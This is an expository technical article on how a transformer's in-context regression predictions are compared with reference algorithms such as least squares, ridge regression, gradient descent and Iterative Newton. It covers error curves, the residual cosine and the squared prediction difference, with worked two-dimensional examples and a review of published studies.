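# Measuring agreement between a trained in-context learner and a reference regression algorithm

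## In-context regression and the algorithms it is compared with

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to learn a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Large language models made this ability well known. Given a few French words with their English translations, such a model will often translate the next word. Studying how this works is hard with language tasks because nobody can write down the best possible answer to an arbitrary prompt. Many researchers therefore use linear regression, the problem of fitting a linear relation to data, where the best answer has a formula and statisticians have long known several ways to reach it.

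Several papers report that a network trained on such problems "implements" one of these known procedures. The value of that claim depends on how agreement between the network and the procedure is measured, and on which procedure is chosen for the comparison.

### The task and the prompt

Each problem starts from a hidden weight vector w, a list of d numbers. An input x is also a list of d numbers, and its label is y = w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. In some experiments the label also carries random noise. A prompt strings together n pairs and one further input:

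(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_query)

The pairs form the context, and the last input is the query. The network has to output the query's label, and the prompt does not contain w.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, used a setup that later work has largely kept. They drew w and every input from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 20 dimensions. They padded each label with zeros to the length of an input and fed the sequence to a transformer, a network whose "attention" layers let each position in a sequence gather information from other positions. The training objective was the squared error after every prefix of the prompt, so the network learned to predict the second label from one pair, the third from two pairs, and so on. Each prompt used a new w, so training for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step covered 32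 million weight vectors, and the network had to infer each one from the context. The trained models' error was close to that of least squares.

A network trained in this way is an in-context learner here, and the known procedure that one sets beside it is the reference algorithm.

A two-dimensional case is small enough to work by hand. Let the true weights be (2, 1) and let the context hold two pairs without noise:

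- x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 2
- x₂ = (1, 1), y₂ = 3

The context inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. All the reference algorithms below use the context only through two summaries, S = XᵀX and Xᵀy. In the example, S = [2 1; 1 1], with a semicolon between rows, and Xᵀy = 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3).

### Least squares and ridge regression

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors on the context. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives Sw = Xᵀy, and so

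w = S⁻¹Xᵀy

whenever S has an inverse. Here S⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2], which gives w = (5 − 3, −5 + 6) = (2, 1). OLS recovers the true weights exactly, as it must when the labels have no noise and the examples cover every direction.

With fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse. This is the underdetermined region. Without the second pair, for example, every vector of the form (2, b) fits the remaining data. OLS then needs a rule for choosing among the vectors that fit, and the usual rule takes the shortest, which is (2, 0) here. The formula is the same with the pseudo-inverse S⁺ in place of S⁻¹. Garg and colleagues point out that when the labels have no noise, the shortest vector is the projection of the true w onto the span of the context inputs. For the query (1, 1) it predicts 2 instead of the true label 3, because the context gives no information about the second coordinate of w.

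The region matters for comparing algorithms because two procedures can both fit the context perfectly and still make different predictions for the query. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) bases its experiments on such problems for this reason.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on long weight vectors. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and its solution is

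w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

with I the identity matrix. For any λ above zero the inverse exists, however short the context. With λ = 1 the example has S + I = [3 1; 1 2], whose inverse is one fifth of [2 −1; −1 3]. The weights are therefore (10 − 3, −5 + 9)/5 = (1.4, 0.8).

The value of λ for a given ridge solution depends on how the loss is scaled. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the summed squared error by 2N, where N is the number of examples, and halves the penalty term. Its λ must be multiplied by N to match the one above, so the ridge solution just computed has λ = 0.5 in that paper's notation.

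### Gradient descent and Iterative Newton

Gradient descent reaches the same goal by small corrections. On half the summed squared error the gradient is Sw − Xᵀy, and with step size η each step is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Swₖ − Xᵀy)

Starting from zero, the first step gives w₁ = ηXᵀy. With η = 0.2 that is (1.0, 0.6) in the example. The second step gives (1.48, 0.88), the third (1.712, 1.008), and the sequence approaches the OLS weights (2, 1). Written out in full, k steps from zero give

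wₖ = η[I + (I − ηS) + (I − ηS)² + … + (I − ηS)ᵏ⁻¹]Xᵀy

Step sizes need the same care as λ. Some papers use half the mean squared error (the summed squared error divided by 2N), and on that loss the first step above has size 0.4.

Many papers propose gradient descent as the network's method because its predictions resemble what attention layers compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that after one step from zero, the prediction is η times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query) over the context, so each label is weighted by the dot product of its input with the query. Attention layers compute weighted sums of much the same form, and a stack of layers could in principle carry out successive steps.

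Plain gradient descent is slow when S stretches some directions much more than others. In the example, the eigenvalues of S, which measure this stretching, are about 2.62 and 0.38. The step size has to stay below 2/2.62, or about 0.76, which slows progress along the direction with the smaller eigenvalue.

Iterative Newton gets around this by improving an estimate M of the inverse of S:

M₀ = αS, Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, wₖ = MₖXᵀy

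The update works because it squares the remainder I − MₖS, which is zero when Mₖ is the exact inverse of S. Substituting the update gives I − Mₖ₊₁S = (I − MₖS)², so a remainder of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the starting constant α as 2/‖SSᵀ‖, where the norm is the square of the largest eigenvalue of S. However, the method converges only if α is positive and strictly below this value. At exactly this value, the remainder along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is −1. The first iteration squares it to 1, so the estimate in that direction falls to zero and stays there.

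In the example, the limit is about 0.29. With α = 0.2, the starting weights are (2.6, 1.6), and one update gives M₁ = [0.28 0.08; 0.08 0.20] and weights (1.64, 1.00). Progress along the weak direction is slow at first, but after eight updates the remainder there is about 0.05%. Gradient descent with step size 0.2 needs roughly 95 steps to reach the same point. In the general rates given by Fu and colleagues, the number of steps needed to reach an error ε grows like κ log(1/ε) for gradient descent and like log κ + log log(1/ε) for Iterative Newton, where κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

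In the underdetermined region, gradient descent and Newton's method both converge to the same solution as OLS, the shortest weight vector that fits the context. Gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the context inputs to w, and so does Newton's method from αS, so neither moves w in directions orthogonal to those inputs.

### Why ridge regression is the best predictor under noise

Suppose that each entry of w comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each label carries Gaussian noise with variance σ². A network that trains on squared error does best, on average, if it outputs the mean of the query's label given the whole prompt. That output is the Bayes-optimal predictor. For this distribution it is ridge regression with

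λ = σ²/τ²

The derivation is short. By Bayes' rule the probability density of w given the context is proportional to

exp(−‖Xw − y‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²)

where the first factor measures how well w explains the labels and the second how plausible w was beforehand. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² leaves ‖Xw − y‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², up to a constant. This is the ridge objective, so the most probable w is the ridge solution. The expression is quadratic in w, which makes the distribution Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak. Predictions are linear in w, so the mean prediction is the query times the mean w.

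In the running example, λ = 1 is the right penalty if the noise and the weights have equal variance. A learner trained under those conditions should predict as if the weights were (1.4, 0.8), even though (2, 1) fits both labels exactly and are the true weights, because it cannot tell from two examples whether the labels contain noise. OLS is more accurate than ridge on this prompt but less accurate on average over the training distribution. Akyürek and colleagues found that their trained learners followed the Bayes-optimal ridge solution as they varied the noise.

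As the noise shrinks to zero, so does the penalty λ, and ridge becomes minimum-norm OLS. For the first pair alone, ridge gives (2/(1 + λ), 0), which becomes (2, 0) as λ goes to zero. Without noise, every vector (2, b) remains possible after that one example. The Gaussian prior is symmetric around zero, so the average value of b is zero. The shortest vector, (2, 0), is therefore the best available guess for this distribution of weights.

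The result depends on its assumptions. If most entries of w are zero, a method that exploits the zeros can do better than least squares. If the noise level varies from prompt to prompt, no single λ is optimal for all of them. Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on two regression tasks, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. The transformer came close to the Bayes-optimal error on both tasks, but ridge with any single fixed λ did not. A poor match with ridge may therefore show only that the penalty was wrong for the prompts used.

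### What it means to implement an algorithm

The weaker meaning of "implement" concerns only outputs. Under Bai and colleagues' definition, a transformer approximately implements ridge regression if its prediction lies within ε of the ridge prediction for every context that meets stated conditions on S and on the size of the solution. In the running example, matrix inversion, gradient descent and Iterative Newton all lead to (2, 1), so a network with the same outputs could be using any of the three or something else. As Zhao notes, the network need not hold a weight vector in readable form, because the computation may be spread over many internal quantities.

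The stronger meaning is that the network's layers carry out the algorithm's steps. Two kinds of evidence bear on this claim, both different from comparing outputs.

In a proof by construction, a theorist writes down network weights that perform the algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues did this for one gradient step and for updating a ridge solution once with one new example. Fu and colleagues did it for k iterations of Newton's method, using k + 8 layers. A construction proves that a transformer can perform the algorithm, but not that training produces one that does.

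Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, addresses this gap for regression with one input and an intercept. Fitting the OLS line then requires dividing the covariance of x and y by the variance of x. Gradient descent achieves the effect of this division through many multiplications and additions. Hagiwara's two-layer construction divides directly, using layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector by the spread of its entries. Hagiwara reports a trained network that divides this way, though under favourable conditions, since the training targets were the OLS predictions themselves and a penalty pushed the network's weights towards zero. In an earlier paper on the same task, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), the construction did not fully account for the trained network's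 output, and one training run may not have used the division at all.

The other kind of evidence comes from probes, small auxiliary models trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal states. On four-dimensional problems, Akyürek and colleagues could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the OLS weights from around layer 12, as one would expect if the network computes the weights from Xᵀy. But a nonlinear probe did better than a linear one, whereas their own constructions store these quantities in linear form. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right, because a network can contain a quantity without using it as the algorithm does.

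Some of the dispute in this literature comes from the two meanings. Fu and colleagues argue that their transformers behave like Newton's method and not like gradient descent, but they claim only that the transformers use some method with second-order information (the curvature of the loss, which S describes), not Iterative Newton specifically. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) treats the mechanism as unsettled and mentions a rival account in which the network infers structure from the examples without executing an algorithm.

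Agreement metrics mostly address the weaker meaning. They treat the learner as a function from prompts to predictions and compare it with the reference algorithm in one of four ways:

- by errors: how far each prediction falls from the true label, and whether the two miss in the same direction on the same prompts;
- by predictions: how far apart the two answers are for the same context and query, whatever the true label;
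- by implied weights: which linear model best describes the learner's answers to many queries with the context held fixed, and how close that model is to the reference weights;
- by responses to changed examples: how much each prediction moves when someone alters a label or an input in the context.

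## Comparing prediction errors

The loosest test of agreement compares only the size of each algorithm's errors. A researcher plots the average squared error of the learner and of the reference algorithm against the number of examples in the context, then checks whether the two curves coincide.

### Error curves

Garg and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 with a 12-layer transformer on the 20-dimensional problems described above. They divided each squared error by the number of dimensions, d, which is also the expected squared error of always predicting zero on these problems. A normalised error of 1 therefore means that the learner has gained nothing from the context. Least squares reaches an error of exactly zero at 20 examples. The transformer's normalised error, averaged over 1,280 prompts, was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40.

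Curves like these are useful for ruling out algorithms. They help rule out, for example, that the network stored the 32 million weight vectors from training and picked whichever best fit the prompt. Garg and colleagues computed that even the best of those vectors would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. The best stored vector would then give an error of about 0.5, but this network's error was close to that of the original network.

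A single gradient step fails for the same reason. One of their weaker baselines estimates w by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the context, which is one gradient step from zero with step size 1/n. With a general step size c/n the estimate is cAw, where A = S/n. For standard Gaussian inputs the average of A is I and the average of A² is (1 + (d + 1)/n)I, which makes the normalised error

1 − 2c + c²(1 + (d + 1)/n)

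The best choice of c reduces this to (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the error is 0.34, more than 500 times the transformer's.

Researchers still use one gradient step as a baseline. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes a test of whether ordinary transformers implement gradient descent. The test gives random linear problems to TinyLlama-1.1B, a small language model trained on text, and compares its mean squared error with that of one gradient step from zero and that of GD++, a preconditioned variant of the step. The paper discusses results only for its classification tasks. The test can show whether TinyLlama is more or less accurate than a gradient step, but equal accuracy would not show how the model reached its answers.

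Two algorithms can have similar errors but work differently, as Hagiwara's measurements suggest. Error here is the squared difference from the OLS prediction, and each prompt holds 50 examples with a single input variable. The best two-layer network had an error of 0.000058. Gradient descent on the slope had an error of 0.0426 after one step and 0.000061 after four, using the best of five step sizes. Judged by error alone, the network resembles four gradient steps. But Hagiwara doubts that two layers can carry out that many, and other evidence in the paper suggests that this network divides instead. The match with four steps is also sensitive to step size, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the four-step error to 0.0021.

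Hagiwara trained ten networks, and three ended with almost the same error, between 0.000090 and 0.000096. To check whether each network's normalisation layer performs the division in the OLS formula, Hagiwara correlated the reciprocal of the spread that the layer divides by with the reciprocal of the variance of x. The correlations for these three networks were 0.35, 0.46 and 0.82. Networks with nearly equal errors therefore seem to differ in how much they rely on that layer for the division.

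A stricter version compares errors on each prompt, which distinguishes algorithms that have similar average errors but fail on different prompts. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) does this for classification. For each of 512 contexts, it plots the trained transformer's loss against the loss after one step of gradient descent, and it also records the distance between the two predictions. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, equal losses imply equal predictions, because the loss determines the probability of the correct class and therefore that of the other class. In regression, two predictions with the same squared error can still differ, because one may be above the true label and the other below it.

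### How far apart two equally accurate predictors can be

Let a and b be the predictions of two algorithms for the same prompt, and y the true label. A prediction minus the true label is a residual, and the gap between two predictions is the difference of their residuals:

a − b = (a − y) − (b − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over prompts gives

SPD = MSE_a + MSE_b − 2E[(a − y)(b − y)]

Here E is the average over prompts, MSE is an algorithm's mean squared error, and SPD is the squared prediction difference, the average of (a − b)². Error curves give the first two terms on the right but not the third, which depends on whether the two algorithms err in the same direction.

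The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of E[(a − y)(b − y)] to √(MSE_a · MSE_b), so

(√MSE_a − √MSE_b)² ≤ SPD ≤ (√MSE_a + √MSE_b)²

If both algorithms have the same error m, their SPD can be anything from 0 to 4m. The lower and upper bounds on SPD are equal only when one of the errors is zero. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, OLS has zero error from 20 examples onwards, so the transformer's SPD from OLS equals its own error. At ten examples, OLS has a normalised error of 0.5, so the bounds allow a normalised SPD as high as 2 for a learner with the same error.

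The running example has a learner that reaches the upper bound. The ridge weights for λ = 1, (1.4, 0.8), fall short of the true weights (2, 1) by (0.6, 0.2). Imagine a "mirror learner" that overshoots by the same amount, with weights (2.6, 1.2). For standard Gaussian queries the average of (v·x)² is the squared length of v, which gives

- an error for ridge of 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40;
- an error for the mirror learner of 0.40;
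- an SPD between them of 1.2² + 0.4² = 1.60.

The two squared errors are equal on every query, so even a prompt-by-prompt plot of errors would show perfect agreement.

### When low error forces agreement

The mirror learner's weights depend on the true weights, which the prompt does not contain and a trained network cannot access. A learner that works from the prompt alone cannot match the error of a Bayes-optimal reference while making different predictions.

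To see why, let b be the Bayes-optimal prediction, the average of y given the prompt, and let a be the prediction of any learner that sees only the prompt. Writing a − y as (a − b) + (b − y), squaring and averaging gives

MSE_a = SPD + MSE_b + 2E[(a − b)(b − y)]

Now hold the prompt fixed and average over the labels that remain possible. Both a and b are then constants, and b − y averages to zero by the definition of b. The last term is therefore zero for every prompt, which leaves

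MSE_a − MSE_b = SPD

The left-hand side is the learner's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum achievable. A learner whose loss is within 0.01 of the minimum has an SPD of at most 0.01 from the Bayes-optimal predictor, so the squared difference between their predictions can exceed 1 on at most 1% of prompts. These bounds hold regardless of how the learner computes its answer.

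In the running example, suppose that the noise and the weights both have variance 1, which makes ridge with λ = 1 Bayes-optimal. Given the two examples, w then has mean (1.4, 0.8) and covariance (S + I)⁻¹, whose diagonal entries are 0.4 and 0.6. The squared error against the query's noiseless label, averaged over this distribution, is 1.00 for ridge, 1.40 for the OLS weights and 2.60 for the mirror weights. The excess over ridge's error is, in each case, the squared distance from the ridge weights. The mirror learner's error equalled ridge's earlier only because the true weights lay exactly halfway between the mirror and ridge weights.

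Several papers use some form of this relation. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) defines a "Bayes Gap" to measure how well a trained model emulates the Bayes-optimal predictor. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the transformer's prediction as the mean of a Gaussian and, under that assumption, equates squared prediction difference with excess risk, up to a constant scale and shift.

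*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) proves that a transformer's predictions are close to those of a modified gradient descent step, and shows that the step's error is comparable to the Bayes-optimal error. It concludes that the transformer approximately learns the Bayes-optimal predictor. This inference from similar errors to similar predictions is sound when the difference between the two errors is small, but weaker if "comparable" means only that their ratio is bounded. For example, a learner with twice the minimum error has an SPD from the Bayes-optimal predictor equal to the minimum error.

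For the noiseless problems of Garg and colleagues, minimum-norm OLS is Bayes-optimal at every context length. A learner whose error curve is close to the OLS curve must therefore make nearly the same predictions as OLS, even in the underdetermined region, where the general bounds allow a large gap. Any network trained well enough would agree closely with OLS on these prompts, so the agreement adds little to knowing that the network's loss is near its minimum.

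The conclusion fails when the reference is not Bayes-optimal. For example, when the labels are noisy, a learner can match the OLS error curve without matching the OLS predictions, even on the training distribution. Consider a learner that predicts twice the Bayes-optimal ridge prediction minus the OLS prediction. It can compute this from the prompt. Its predictions are as far from the ridge predictions as the OLS predictions are, but on the opposite side, so it has the same excess loss and the same error curve as OLS. In the running example, its weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the OLS weights are (2, 1), which gives an SPD of 1.60.

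Experiments with language models show how hard it can be to judge excess loss from a plot. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave the Qwen-3 models up to 49 examples of a random function and asked for its value at a new input. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, each with a "kernel" that controls how smooth the functions are. Gaussian-process regression with the right kernel and noise level is the Bayes-optimal method. The models' error curves generally approached the curve for this method as the number of examples grew. Yet the kernel that made the models' predictions most probable was one for rough functions, even where the true functions were smooth.

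If the models' loss had really reached the minimum, their predictions would match those of the smooth-kernel regression. But the result may not show a real mismatch. Akata and colleagues found that actual Gaussian-process regression with a smooth kernel produced the same preference for rough kernels, because rough kernels spread their probability more widely. Correcting for this made smoother kernels win in some cases, though the models' predictions still favoured functions that vary over shorter distances.

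Error curves can also look close because they span a narrow range, even when the predictions differ by much of what there was to learn. The paper gives a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. With these values, always predicting zero has a mean absolute error of about 0.036, and a predictor that knew the function exactly would still have an error of 0.025. The upper reference curve comes from copying the label of the nearest earlier input, which has an error of at least 0.036 because it copies that label's noise as well. For functions that vary over short distances, the models beat Gaussian-process regression when they had few examples. No method can beat a Bayes-optimal one on average, so either the reference was not quite optimal or the difference came from sampling.

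Comparing the predictions directly resolves such doubts. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence. During training, their losses plateaued near those of four known predictors. The paper then measures the divergence between the transformer's predicted probabilities and those of each predictor, and finds that the transformer almost always approximates one of the four.

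### The residual cosine

Fu and colleagues proposed a metric that keeps the direction of each error. An algorithm works through a sequence of n + 1 examples and predicts each label, from the second onwards, using all the earlier pairs. Its residuals form a vector

r = (prediction for x₂ − y₂, …, prediction for xₙ₊₁ − yₙ₊₁)

For two algorithms a and b, the residual cosine is the average over random sequences of

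r_a·r_b / (‖r_a‖ ‖r_b‖)

The measure that Fu and colleagues call "similarity of errors" is a normalised version of the term that error curves leave out. It equals 1 when one algorithm's residuals are a positive multiple of the other's, and −1 when they are a negative multiple, as with ridge and the mirror learner.

Dividing by the lengths removes the size of the errors from the comparison. The table below shows the effect on the running example. The context is fixed and the residuals are computed over many standard Gaussian queries, so the residual cosine equals the cosine of the angle between the two algorithms' errors in the weights. Each row compares one predictor with ridge at λ = 1, and the gradient steps have size 0.2.

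| Predictor | Weights | Squared error | SPD from ridge | Residual cosine with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Mirror learner | (2.6, 1.2) | 0.40 | 1.60 | −1 |
| Two gradient steps | (1.48, 0.88) | 0.28 | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| One gradient step | (1.0, 0.6) | 1.16 | 0.20 | 0.998 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 5.00 | 2.60 | 0.990 |

The metric detects the mirror learner, which the error comparison could not. But it scores one gradient step higher than two, even though the predictions after two steps are about 16 times closer to ridge by SPD. It also gives a score of 0.99 to a predictor that ignores the context.

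The last row reflects a general distortion. A predictor whose outputs are near zero has residuals near −y, so two such predictors have nearly the same residuals and score close to 1 even if their small outputs are unrelated. Ridge is not near zero in the example, but it errs by shrinking the weights towards zero, so its error points in nearly the same direction as −w.

High scores can therefore coexist with large differences in accuracy. Fu and colleagues compared their transformer with an LSTM, an older network that reads items one at a time and has limited memory. The LSTM's squared error was much higher, about the same as that of Iterative Newton after five iterations, which is still far from the OLS solution. Yet its residual cosine with Iterative Newton was 0.920, compared with 0.991 for the transformer. The order of the scores is more informative than their level. The LSTM's highest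 score was 0.954, with online gradient descent, which updates the weights using only the newest example. The transformer scored 0.806 with that method.

Pooling over context lengths introduces another distortion, because early prompts have much larger residuals than late ones. The size of the effect follows from the expected error of OLS. After t noiseless examples, with t below d, the OLS weights lack the part of w outside the span of the context inputs. That part lies in d − t dimensions, and since each coordinate of w has variance 1, its expected squared length is d − t. For a standard Gaussian query, the expected squared error of OLS is therefore

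d − t for t < d, and 0 from t = d onwards

Fu and colleagues use d = 20 and run t from 1 to 40. The expected squared errors of OLS are 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 1, which add up to 190. The first ten prompts account for 145 of that, or 76%, and the last 21 contribute nothing.

The consequence is that a pooled score hardly registers what a learner does with a long context. Take a learner that matches OLS exactly up to 19 examples and then has an expected squared error of 1 on every later prompt, where OLS makes no error at all. In Garg and colleagues' units that is an error of 0.05, more than 80 times what their transformer had at 40 examples. The summed squared residuals are 190 for OLS and 211 for the learner, and the dot product is 190, so the residual cosine is about √(190/211), or 0.95. (This takes the ratio of the averages instead of the average of the ratios, so it is approximate.)

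The same arithmetic gives a baseline for judging low scores. A predictor that always outputs zero has summed squared residuals of 40 × 20 = 800, and its dot product with the OLS residuals is again 190. It therefore scores about √(190/800), or 0.49, without learning anything. Fu and colleagues report a similar value, 0.51, between the first layer of their transformer and a converged Iterative Newton. Scoring each context length separately would remove the weighting, but with noiseless labels the cosine with OLS is undefined from t = d onwards because the OLS residual is zero.

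Noise in the query's label also pushes the score towards 1. Suppose that y is the clean label plus independent noise of variance σ². The noise enters both residuals with the same sign. If e_a and e_b are the two algorithms' errors measured against the clean label, with mean squares m_a and m_b, the cosine over many queries becomes

(E[e_a e_b] + σ²) / √((m_a + σ²)(m_b + σ²))

As σ² grows, this score approaches 1 whatever the algorithms predict. For ridge and the mirror learner, the numerator is −0.40 + σ² and the denominator is 0.40 + σ², so the score rises from −1 without noise to 0.43 when the noise variance is 1 and 0.82 when it is 4. Their SPD stays at 1.60 because it depends only on the difference between their predictions, not on the label. Fu and colleagues used noiseless labels in most of their experiments. With noisy synthetic data, a researcher can avoid the problem by measuring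 residuals from w·x instead of from the label.

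## Comparing individual predictions

Comparing two algorithms' predictions directly avoids the distortion that label noise causes in the residual cosine. Akyürek and colleagues relied on this comparison in their 2022 experiments, which are the source of the claim that transformers move from gradient descent to ridge regression to least squares as they get deeper.

### Computing the squared prediction difference

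Write A(D) for the function that an algorithm A produces from a context D. In full, the SPD of two algorithms is

SPD(A₁, A₂) = E[(A₁(D)(x′) − A₂(D)(x′))²]

where the average runs over random contexts D and separate random queries x′. To estimate it, a researcher

1. draws a weight vector, some inputs and their labels to form a context, and then a query;
2. feeds the context and the query to the trained network and records its prediction;
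3. runs the reference algorithm on the same context and applies the result to the same query;
4. squares the gap between the two predictions and averages over many such draws.

In the running example, OLS predicts 3 for the query (1, 1) and ridge with λ = 1 predicts 2.2, so the squared gap is 0.64. For the query (1, −3), both predict −1 and the gap is zero. The squared gap averages 0.40 over standard Gaussian queries. Estimating this average precisely takes many queries. With this one context, the standard error is about 14% of the average for 100 queries and about 4% for 1,280.

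The comparison takes less computation when the transformer was trained on every prefix of a prompt, because a single sequence of 40 pairs then yields a prediction for every context length up to 39. The researcher can compute a separate SPD for each length.

Some networks output a probability distribution instead of a number. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses the mean of that distribution as the prediction. Sampling a prediction instead would add the distribution's variance to the SPD, even if the mean matched the reference.

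### Giving the value a scale

When weights and inputs have variance 1, a noiseless label has variance d, so the same relative disagreement produces a larger SPD in higher dimensions. Akyürek and colleagues therefore divide SPD by d, as Garg and colleagues did with their errors.

Because the measure is squared, a small value can make the gap between predictions look smaller than it is. For example, a normalised SPD of 0.01 in eight dimensions is a raw SPD of 0.08. The typical gap between the two algorithms' predictions is the square root of that, 0.28, which is about 10% of the labels' standard deviation of 2.83.

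Dividing by d works only if the label variance is d. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* gives the weights variance 1/d, so noiseless labels already have variance 1, and dividing by d would make agreement look d times closer. Dividing by d also fails when an experiment changes the weight variance. If the weight variance τ² and the noise variance σ² both rise fourfold, the right ridge penalty stays the same and all the labels double. The SPD between two ridge predictors then quadruples, although they agree as well as before. Dividing by the label variance, dτ² + σ², avoids both problems.

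When the task is easy, dividing by label variance can still make a large difference from the reference look small. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) reports how far networks fall short of Bayes-optimal ridge in R², the share of label variance that a predictor explains. The shortfall is about 1% for a transformer in 25 dimensions and 17–18% for the paper's own spiking network across a range of dimensions. Since excess loss over the Bayes-optimal predictor equals SPD, the transformer's SPD from ridge is also about 1% of the label variance. But ridge has an R² of 0.977 in 25 dimensions, which leaves only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, so the transformer's SPD is roughly 40% of ridge's own error.

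A third scale is the distance between the candidate references. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed pool of weight vectors and compared their predictions with two references, ridge regression and an average over the pool that gives more weight to vectors that fit the context. With about a million vectors in the pool, the SPD between the two references grew as the dimension rose from 8 to 32, while the transformer's SPD from ridge hardly changed. The same small gap from ridge is therefore stronger evidence against the pool average in 32 dimensions than in 8.

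The square root of SPD obeys the triangle inequality, so if a learner is at distance r from reference A, and A is at distance R from reference B, the learner is at least R − r from B. A small SPD between the learner and A therefore rules out B only if R is much larger than r.

### The noiseless study

Akyürek and colleagues' first experiment used eight-dimensional problems without noise, with 40 pairs in each sequence. They searched over depth, width and number of attention heads, and the best network on validation data had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four heads. They trained for 500,000 steps and compared the network with five kinds of reference:

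- nearest neighbours, which average the labels of the three context inputs closest to the query, either equally or with more weight on closer inputs;
- one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights once for each example in turn;
- one step of gradient descent on the whole context;
- ridge regression;
- OLS.

The normalised SPD between the network and OLS was below 0.01 for almost every number of examples. The other reference algorithms differed more from the network, especially the nearest-neighbour methods, and a comparison of implied weights gave the same ranking.

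An SPD of 0.01 from OLS is easily small enough to rule out a single gradient step. In section 2's notation, the best possible step has a normalised error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), and *Finite Sample Analysis and Bounds of Generalization Error of Gradient Descent* (2024) derives an equivalent formula for a general step size. Because OLS is Bayes-optimal on these problems, subtracting its error from the step's error gives the SPD between the two. With four examples in eight dimensions, this SPD is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. By the triangle inequality, a learner within 0.01 of OLS then has an SPD of at least 0.11 from any single gradient step.

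An SPD of 0.01 cannot rule out ridge regression with a small penalty. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, ridge shrinks the OLS weights by the fraction λ/(s + λ). With λ = 0.1 and a typical eigenvalue of several units, the shrinkage is 1 or 2%, which is far too small to detect from an SPD of 0.01. The two methods' predictions differ noticeably only when S has an eigenvalue close to zero, which happens mainly when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

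### Which context lengths to average over

The next table gives the normalised SPD between OLS and three alternatives on noiseless problems in eight dimensions. The gradient step uses the best step size for each context length. The "random fit" is a hypothetical learner that samples a weight vector from the prior, restricted to those that fit the context exactly.

| Examples | One gradient step | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Random fit |
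|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | under 0.0001 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.19 | under 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.44 | about 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.53 | about 0.07 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.18 | about 0.00001 | 0 |

From eight examples onwards, only one weight vector fits, so every algorithm that fits the context exactly gives the same answer. Including these longer contexts in an average therefore dilutes differences in how algorithms choose among the vectors that fit shorter ones. The random fit has an average SPD of 0.50 from OLS over contexts of one to seven examples, but only 0.09 over contexts of one to 39. A learner that chose the minimum-norm vector but had an SPD of 0.09 at every length because of other errors would have the same overall average. Averaging over only underdetermined contexts distinguishes the two, and Akyürek and colleagues do this in their noise and depth studies.

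This choice does not help with every pair of algorithms. On average, a gradient step is further from OLS over the long contexts than over the short ones, because a single step still has a sizeable error after 40 examples. Ridge with λ = 0.1 is furthest from OLS at eight examples, just outside the range included in the underdetermined average.

Raventós and colleagues, also working in eight dimensions, averaged over all context lengths. The dilution is milder in their case because their sequences had only 16 pairs, so half of the predictions were based on fewer than eight examples. Their labels were also noisy, which leaves the weights uncertain even in longer contexts.

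### The noise study

Akyürek and colleagues then added noise to the labels. For each of several combinations of noise variance σ² and weight variance τ², they computed the SPD between the trained network and ridge regression with various penalties, averaged over the underdetermined region. In every case the penalty with the smallest SPD was the Bayes-optimal one, σ²/τ².

This is stronger evidence than a single close match, because the theory predicts how the best penalty should change, and the network's predictions changed accordingly. SPD can detect this change when noise is substantial. In the running example, doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 changes the ridge weights from (1.4, 0.8) to (1.09, 0.64), an SPD of 0.12. Halving the penalty from 1 to 0.5 gives an SPD of 0.07.

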